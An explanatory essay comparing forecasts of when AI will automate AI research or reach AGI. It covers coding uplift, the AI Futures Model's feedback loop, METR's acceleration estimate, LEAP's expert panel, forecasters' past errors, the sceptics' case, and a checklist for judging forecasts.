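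Lifland and colleagues prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate uplift − 1. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2, that uplift − 1 doubled every five months, and that uplift would have to reach 20 before AI could replace a company's programmers. Uplift − 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If uplift in August was 1.04, the lowest figure Kokotajlo took seriously, the date moves to spring 2030. If it was 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in the spring, the date moves to September 2027.

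### When AI speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Model adds a feedback loop to these trends. Better AI writes code faster and chooses better experiments, which improves the methods for training the next AI. The model runs thousands of simulations with different settings, because nobody knows the right value for most of them.

Each simulation passes through three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. The model estimates when this stage ends, with the arrival of the automated coder, by extending a trend such as time horizons while allowing for changes in compute and staff. In the second stage, AI improves at research taste until it reaches the level of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). How long this takes depends on how good AI's taste already was when it took over coding, and on how much a shortage of compute for experiments slows the work. In the third stage, AI improves itself without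 needing human researchers.

Better taste gets more out of each experiment, but good ideas become harder to find, and whether the loop runs away depends on which effect is stronger. With the median settings of December 2025 and gains from taste alone, each doubling of research speed after SAR took 20% longer than the last. If the first doubling takes a year, three take 3.6 years. In the group's earlier model, behind the *AI 2027* scenario, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last, so three would take 2.2 years. In the newer model, doubling times shrank in 38% of simulations.

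The December version had also pushed full coding automation back by three to five years. About two of those years came from giving early AI assistants a smaller effect on research. The older model had left out the fact that ideas get harder to find, and a bug had exaggerated the gains from AI that couldn't yet automate all coding. These corrections were reasonable, but they made the new model less likely to predict a large acceleration before AI could do all the coding.

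### How METR's estimate became a forecast for 2027

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues revised the forecast in response to METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they converted into an AI-driven acceleration by a factor of 1.7. Two simple calculations from METR's main estimate of 1.9 give about the same figure. If AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase above 1, the AI-driven factor is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, the factor is 1.9^0.8, or 1.67.

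Less than three months earlier, even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November was less than 4%. A rough calculation shows why. If his coding uplift of 2 in August grew as he expected, it would reach 2.5 in November. If AI sped up all research work by that factor, then under Greenblatt's formula and the growth rates used earlier for Anthropic's staff polls, methods would improve 1.66 times as fast and models 1.35 times as fast. For an acceleration of 1.7, methods would have to improve 2.3 times as fast, which requires a labour uplift of 4.7.

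Lifland and colleagues looked for the part of their model that had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. They also used several simpler methods to estimate when SAR would arrive.

| Method | What it assumes | Date of SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Progress keeps its recent pace, without speeding up further | July or September 2027 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic keeps automating research tasks at its recent rate | Late 2027 |
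| Uplift per ECI point | Each point on the index adds more to research speed than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The gain that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| A simple model by Davidson | AI improves its own software in a runaway loop | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulations with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 count | February 2027 (median) |

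Two rows give two dates each. For research taste, only one of the two dates comes from a calculation that allows for uncertainty in its settings. For uplift per ECI point, the July date is calculated by assuming that AI did no meaningful automation a year earlier, and the December date by using the gains that staff reported.

The filtered model gives the earliest date because it keeps only simulations that reached an acceleration of 1.7 by November. Very few did, and those tended to have unusually capable AI. In the median surviving simulation, AI's research taste already matched a typical human researcher's in September 2026. The date moves later if the simulations must also show an acceleration of 1.2 in May, because the acceleration is then growing more slowly.

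All the forecasters in the group now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In August, Kokotajlo gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive before 2028.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them rely on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic reports about itself. METR's lower estimate, which included models from all developers, was a pace of 1.4. If AI caused 80% of that speed-up, the AI-driven acceleration is 1.32, almost the same as the 1.35 implied by Kokotajlo's August settings. On that reading, the old model wasn't wrong and there is much less reason to move the date.

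Cotra reached an even earlier date in November, arguing that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The time it would take to make what used to be three years of progress shows how much compounding matters.

| What happens to the pace, starting at twice the old one | Time for three old years of progress |
|---|---|
| It stays the same | 18 months |
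| It rises by 20% after each old year of progress | 15 months |
| It doubles after each old year of progress | 10.5 months |

In the last case, the steps take 6, 3 and 1.5 months and keep halving, so infinitely many would fit into one year. In the middle case, infinitely many would take three years. METR's data cover too short a period to show which row fits best. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts that timelines should shorten but puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, partly because small changes in the acceleration move the date so much.

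### If growth in inputs slows around 2030

All these calculations would change if developers could no longer increase their inputs so quickly. The AI Futures Project lists chip production, investment, recruitment and energy as possible limits. In its December model, the project assumed slower growth in compute and staff than in its previous model, which pushed its forecast for the automation of coding about a year later.

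Current growth in spending can't last long. If the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft kept growing by about 70% a year, it would reach about $6 trillion in 2030. Electricity would run short sooner. If OpenAI's data centres kept expanding as fast as they did from 2023 to 2025, they would need about 530 gigawatts by the end of 2030, more than the average electricity use of the United States. A company that doubled its staff every year would have sixteen times as many people after four years, and there aren't enough experienced researchers for several companies to do that.

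How much a slowdown in compute growth changes the date depends on how far away AGI is. Suppose the ECI rises by 14 points a year while compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve sixfold. Suppose also that from 2031, compute grows only 1.5-fold a year and methods improve threefold, because researchers have less new compute for experiments. At the same return per unit of effective compute, the index would then rise by about 6 points a year.

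| AGI's distance from the end-2026 frontier | Date without a slowdown | Date with a slowdown from 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 ECI points | Late 2029 | Late 2029 |
| 100 ECI points | Early 2034 | Early 2038 |

This is why some people at AI companies have said that AGI will come either within a few years or much later. *METR Time Horizons* calls that a little overstated but agrees with the reasoning, since expanding compute at the current rate after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. The limits are a good reason to keep a long tail of late dates in any forecast, but they are a weak objection to SAR in 2027 or 2028 because companies have already ordered or started building much of the capacity for those years. AI that does the work of researchers would also make the staff shortage matter less.

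### Experiments and judgment

A more direct objection to the early dates is that faster thinking may not help much when every idea has to be tested. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with AI researchers about a scenario with abundant AI labour. Most said the main constraint would be the time needed to run experiments. One said that researchers already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, so extra thinking wouldn't speed up progress enormously.

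The size of this effect depends on how well labour can stand in for compute. Greenblatt's formula lets extra labour make up for part of a shortage, for example by designing smaller experiments. A stricter formula with the same weights is:

progress in methods = 1 ÷ (0.55 ÷ labour + 0.45 ÷ research compute)

Labour and compute are both 1 before AI helps. The table keeps research compute at 1.

| Gain in labour | Progress with Greenblatt's formula | Progress with the stricter formula |
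|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.5× | 1.4× |
| 10× | 3.5× | 2.0× |
| 1,000× | 45× | 2.2× |

The two formulas are hard to tell apart with a twofold gain, but with a thousandfold gain the stricter one almost rules out an explosion that the other allows. A 1.7-fold acceleration from AI would be some evidence against the stricter formula, because that acceleration requires methods to improve 2.3 times as fast. The evidence is weak if Anthropic also gave its researchers more compute, as Tadepalli thinks it did.

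*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This finding supports the early dates, but Anthropic redacted the details that outsiders would need to check it. A shortage of good training data could cause delays. Partly for this reason, the forecast Eli Lifland made in December 2025 was later than the model's.

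The case for a bottleneck in judgment is stronger. Once AI can write any code that researchers ask for, further progress depends on choosing what to try, and progress in that skill is hard to measure. The AI Futures Model estimates it indirectly, from how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other tests. It also has to extrapolate from differences between humans to skill far beyond any human's. If a researcher three standard deviations above the median chooses experiments that are 3.7 times as valuable as the median researcher's, then by the same rule an AI nine standard deviations above the median would choose experiments about 50 times as valuable (3.7³), though nobody knows whether experiments that much better exist.

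The little direct evidence on current models doesn't fit the filtered simulations well. In their median case, AI matches a typical researcher's taste in September 2026 and the best researcher's by February 2027. But in METR's November tests, models designed AI evaluations, and researchers found none of them useful. Designing evaluations is only one kind of research, and Anthropic's unreleased models may be better at it, but a typical researcher at a leading laboratory would probably produce a useful design at least some of the time.

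## Weighing forecasters who disagree

Forecasters who have seen much the same evidence give dates that are decades apart. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's authors thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. In spring 2026, the median expert on a large panel put AGI in 2050. The two groups forecast different events under different conditions, which explains some of the gap but not most.

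### Who expects what

The heads of AI companies name some of the earliest dates for AGI and define it loosely. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of the near future, noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Anthropic more specifically predicted "powerful AI", roughly a system that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research made this prediction precise enough to check and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true.

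Other leaders describe goals or impressions, which nobody can mark right or wrong. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in October 2025 that his company had an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but added "We may totally fail at this goal", according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta calls superintelligence "in sight", as Gizmodo reports in *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

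In his State of AI Report of October 2026, the investor Nathan Benaich made nine predictions for the next 12 months. The last is simply "AGI 2027". In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Jason Lee (2026) points out that Benaich doesn't define AGI, although he grades his own predictions every year.

The forecast with the most careful definition of AGI comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions AI scientists, economists, industry figures and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), LEAP counts a system as AGI if it is on sale and meets two conditions. It must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five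 times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

Surveys of AI researchers reach more people but are less recent. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, if science continued without disruption.

Prediction platforms, which combine forecasts from anyone who submits one, use their own milestones. The best-known AGI question on Metaculus requires a machine to pass a long Turing test and assemble a complicated model car, so the forecast date depends partly on progress in robotics.

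| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benaich | "AGI", undefined | 2027 | October 2026 |
| Anthropic | Matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | By early 2027 | 2025 |
| Altman | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a goal) | October 2025 |
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | Probably in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
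| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | November 2026 |
| LEAP superforecasters | LEAP's AGI | 2047, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| LEAP experts | LEAP's AGI | 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| AI researchers | Machines better at every task | 50% by 2047 | 2023 |

Some forecasters are predicting different events. Mowshowitz lists six possible end points, from the first system with a given ability to the death of every human. The safety researcher Paul Christiano said in November that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months, which is a forecast about control as much as ability. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

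### How much of the gap comes from definitions

SAR is a narrower milestone than LEAP's AGI, so it is fairer to compare LEAP's forecast with the 35% to 65% chance Lifland and colleagues give that AI will be better than top experts before 2028.

The panel's median date of 2050 also needs adjusting, because it assumes that AGI will arrive before 2100, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. Under the same assumption, the chance of AGI is 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The overall chance by 2039 is therefore about 0.8 × 25% = 20%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is around 2057. This adjustment is approximate because it combines medians from different questions, but it makes the gap between the forecasts wider than the headline dates suggest.

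Other adjustments narrow the disagreement. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development. If there is a 30% chance that somebody does, and this would delay the milestone beyond 2027, their range falls to between 25% and 46%. LEAP also asked when more than half of its panellists would agree that AGI exists, so its date includes the time needed to put the system on sale at an acceptable price and to convince people. If that takes three years, the same range applies to the end of 2030. The median expert doesn't reach even 20% until 2039, so on these assumptions the panel and the most cautious AI Futures author still disagree by at least nine years.

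Some of that nine-year gap may be due to when the forecasts were made. LEAP's survey closed on 11 May, before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report on Anthropic, which led the AI Futures authors to move their own dates earlier.

Experts also disagree widely when they answer the same question, and different definitions can't explain that spread. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81%, while another quarter put it at 30%. (These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize.)

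Wording can shift one person's answer by decades. In a 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable only by 2116. Both questions were about what would be feasible, and occupations are made up of tasks, so the answers should have been close. Anyone who quotes the 2047 date from that survey should also give the 2116 one.

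LEAP has had trouble with wording too. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* found that an early question had asked panellists to predict other panellists' judgments, and the institute revised its report. Expecting a quarter of the panel to call progress "rapid" is different from giving rapid progress a 25% chance. The 2026 question avoids this confusion by asking for the probability that a majority will agree.

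### From predicting too early to predicting too late

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), the classic study of early forecasts, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates looked much like amateurs'. Most of these forecasters had no method that anyone could test, so we can infer little from their failure about forecasts that extend measured trends. But it is a good reason to distrust intuition, including the intuition that AGI is far away.

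More recent forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a large tournament on threats to humanity, called the XPT. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that its superforecasters gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060 and a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on 38 questions that have since been settled. Language models did significantly better on tests such as MMLU than participants had expected, and superforecasters underestimated AI the most.

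In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. He included his own, some of which he had made as a LEAP panellist.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
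| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
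| AI solves a famous open mathematical problem | AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The mathematics forecast had the largest error. More than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences took part in that survey, and their median forecast was about 28 years too late. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

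He names two other causes of his errors. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Some of the newest LEAP forecasts already look too slow. In spring 2026 the median expert expected the longest 80% horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year, but Claude Mythos Preview had been measured at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The same experts expected an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2028. By November METR's longest 50% horizons were around a working week. If the 80% horizon was still between a tenth and a fifth as long, it was already 4 to 8 hours.

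Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to correct such an error by the right amount. In January, her 80% upper bound for the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was about 40 hours. In March, she raised her best guess to more than 100 hours. The November figure, about a working week, is at the top of her January range and well below her March guess, although METR had changed its tasks in between.

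The forecasters' record justifies moving the panel's date for AGI earlier, but it doesn't show by how much. Todd's FrontierMath forecast allowed 64 months for progress that took about 13. Dividing the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 by the same factor of five would give 2031. But FrontierMath consists of problems with checkable answers, on which progress has been unusually fast, whereas LEAP's AGI must succeed in every non-physical occupation. Forecasters did much better on the wider economy, where Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now.

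### AI 2027 and its authors' changing dates

*AI 2027* is easier to score than most forecasts because Kokotajlo and colleagues made many numerical predictions in it. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on these numbers was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to 70–90%. At that pace, an event the scenario places 24 months after its April 2025 publication would take 27 to 34 months, arriving between mid-2027 and early 2028.

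The average covers very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, above the predicted $18 billion. By September 2026, according to Todd, the largest AI company was earning around $65 billion a year, while the scenario predicted $38 billion. Some political predictions were wrong. China hadn't merged its AI projects by mid-2026, and the public paid less attention to AI than predicted.

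Second Thoughts objected to the 65% figure because it came mostly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. On the measure closest to real ability, how much AI speeds up research, the authors' own estimate was only 17% of what they had predicted. One of them replied that revenue, which does reflect usefulness, had since overtaken the scenario. In November, Lifland and colleagues judged from METR's report that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Since this measure went from 17% of the predicted level to five months ahead in nine months, it is changing extraordinarily fast or is very hard to estimate, and probably both.

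The AI Futures Project explains in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that 2027 was the AI 2027 authors' modal year for AGI, meaning the single most likely one. Many readers took it to be the median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 43% later or never. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030 because the total doesn't pass 50% until then. The authors' medians were later than the scenario, so events can run behind the scenario and still be ahead of what the authors expected.

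Their medians have moved in both directions.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Lifland | Better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2032 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Same | 2031 |
| July 2025 | Lifland | Same | 2033 |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Same | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | End of 2028 |
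| November 2026 | All of the update's authors | SAR | During 2027 |

The milestone varies across the table, and only rows with the same milestone are directly comparable. The forecasts' conditions also changed. Until August, some of the authors assumed that nothing would slow development, and others hadn't thought much about whether anything would. They then agreed to forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as technically possible.

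In July 2025, Lifland moved his date later, mainly because he and his colleagues had corrected errors in their model, which is a good reason to revise a forecast. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* adds that changes by one person can be more informative than changes in a group's average, which may shift only because different people answered. LEAP's averages avoid this problem because the same 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question twice, nine months apart. On a ten-level scale of AI's impact by 2040, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups moved in the same direction as the AI Futures authors did in 2026, but much less.

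Still, a date that moves two years later and then several years earlier within 18 months depends heavily on the latest evidence. In a related complaint about November's revisions, Mowshowitz thinks many people were catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting for months.

### When company leaders were wrong

The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions. Five had come due by September 2026, and four of those had failed.

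- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025.
- Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them.

The fifth, Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, came true. Christiano, who now fears a takeover within a year, had bet against it.

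One success in five is a low rate, but the site is anonymous and picks the loudest claims, which are likely to be bolder than average. Pass-or-fail grading also treats a prediction that comes true a year late the same as one that comes true 50 years late. Todd measured the delay instead and found that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it tended to happen in 6 to 18 months.

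Hinton made a different kind of error. The number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. His grade in the ledger is based on employment, although he also made a claim about the software's ability. Software can read scans well even if it doesn't replace the people who talk to patients and other doctors, and even if hospitals aren't ready to use it.

### The sceptics' case

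Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor build their argument on that distinction. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity, which changed nearly everything but took decades. Researchers invent methods, companies turn these into products, and people and institutions then have to change how they work. Each stage moves at its own speed. Factory owners at first gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came when they redesigned the whole factory around many small motors. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, experience has to come from careful real use, which nobody can hurry. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that intelligence is a single quantity in which machines could far surpass people, and they expect human work to consist increasingly of directing and supervising AI.

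The absence of a large effect on output and jobs fits this view, but it is weak evidence because Todd expected the same while thinking that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. Growth in revenue and in the share of work done with AI both exceeded most forecasts, which fits less well with an expectation of slow adoption, though 5.7% of tasks is still a small share. Eighteen months is too short to settle the central claim, which concerns decades.

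Another group holds that today's methods lack something essential. *My AI Predictions for 2027* argues that a model without lasting memory of its own work, however clever it is in the moment, is like a person whose long explorations of a problem keep getting cut short, and who each time forgets which paths had looked promising. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues more broadly that predicting text doesn't give a system a working model of the physical world or an ability to plan in it. The AI Forecast Ledger lists as still open his prediction that human-level AI is about a decade away.

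Mathematics has provided one clear test of these forecasts, and the sceptics were wrong. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026, Todd reports, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. The memory argument would have suggested that such problems were out of reach. Its defenders can reply that a proof checker identifies failed paths, so the model needs to remember less.

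The same argument has more support outside mathematics. In July, Epoch AI tested models on a board game and found little sign that they learn from their losses. Nobody has shown whether this weakness can keep AI from doing most jobs, or whether good notes and easy repetition are enough to compensate for it.

### What the camps would have to see

The two sides disagree most clearly about whether progress on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to other cognitive work. This affects LEAP's date more than the date for SAR, because an AI could take over most AI research, much of which is programming, while remaining a poor negotiator. It would still have to choose good experiments, so METR's judgment tasks are worth watching. If models start to design evaluations that researchers use, the late dates become harder to defend.

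Disagreement about feedback and bottlenecks matters more for what follows SAR than for when SAR arrives. Lifland and colleagues get a 2027 date for SAR from the recent rate of progress, even if AI speeds up research no further. But without stronger feedback, SAR may not quickly lead to AI that is better than experts at everything else. A forecaster can therefore accept their date for SAR and still put AGI well into the 2030s, for example because experiments take time or other kinds of work provide little training data.

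The speed of adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise, can't account for much of LEAP's date. The panel's definition requires a system to be on sale at a reasonable price, but nobody has to use it. Experts who chose 2050 because companies change slowly were answering a different question. Adoption is crucial for forecasts of unemployment or economic growth, since AGI could arrive long before it affects either.

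For a reader who can't decide between the camps, averaging their probabilities describes the uncertainty better than averaging their dates. Suppose one camp gives AGI an 80% chance by 2035, with a median of 2028, and the other gives it 15%, with a median of 2057. The midpoint of the medians is about 2042, a year neither camp considers especially likely. Averaging the probabilities gives 47.5% by 2035, with most of the rest spread over later decades. That forecast calls for different plans than a single date of 2042 would. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when nothing decisive happens that year.

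### A checklist for reading a forecast

1. **Milestone.** Find out what the system must do, how well, at what cost and who will decide. "AGI 2027" fails at this step, because in a year's time its author could defend almost any grade. FutureSearch compared repeat forecasters by using one shared definition, the automation of most purely cognitive work at better quality, speed and cost than people offer, but admits that it is a stretch for some of them.
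2. **Conditions.** Look for phrases such as "if science continues undisrupted" or "if AGI arrives before 2100". To remove a condition, multiply the forecast by the probability that the condition holds, then add whatever chance remains if it doesn't.
3. **Distribution.** Ask whether a date is a mode, a median or a target, and ask for the dates at 10% and 90% as well. In August Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures authors, thought his model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. A single date would have hidden that doubt.
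4. **Incentives.** A reader of *The case for AGI by 2030* compares the heads of AI companies to those of tobacco and cryptocurrency firms, since they need investors to believe in short timelines. Others have motives too. Lifland and colleagues want a pause in development, for which an early date is a strong argument, and a well-known sceptic has a reputation to protect. An incentive is a reason to check a forecast against outside data, and company leaders did rather well when Todd did so.
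5. **Past scores.** Prefer people who gave probabilities and published the results. The Brier score is (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Todd's 7% for a famous mathematical problem scores 0.86, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One question proves little, so look for a long list graded by a fixed rule. Benaich counts a prediction with several parts as correct only if every part came true, and by that rule his previous ten produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses.
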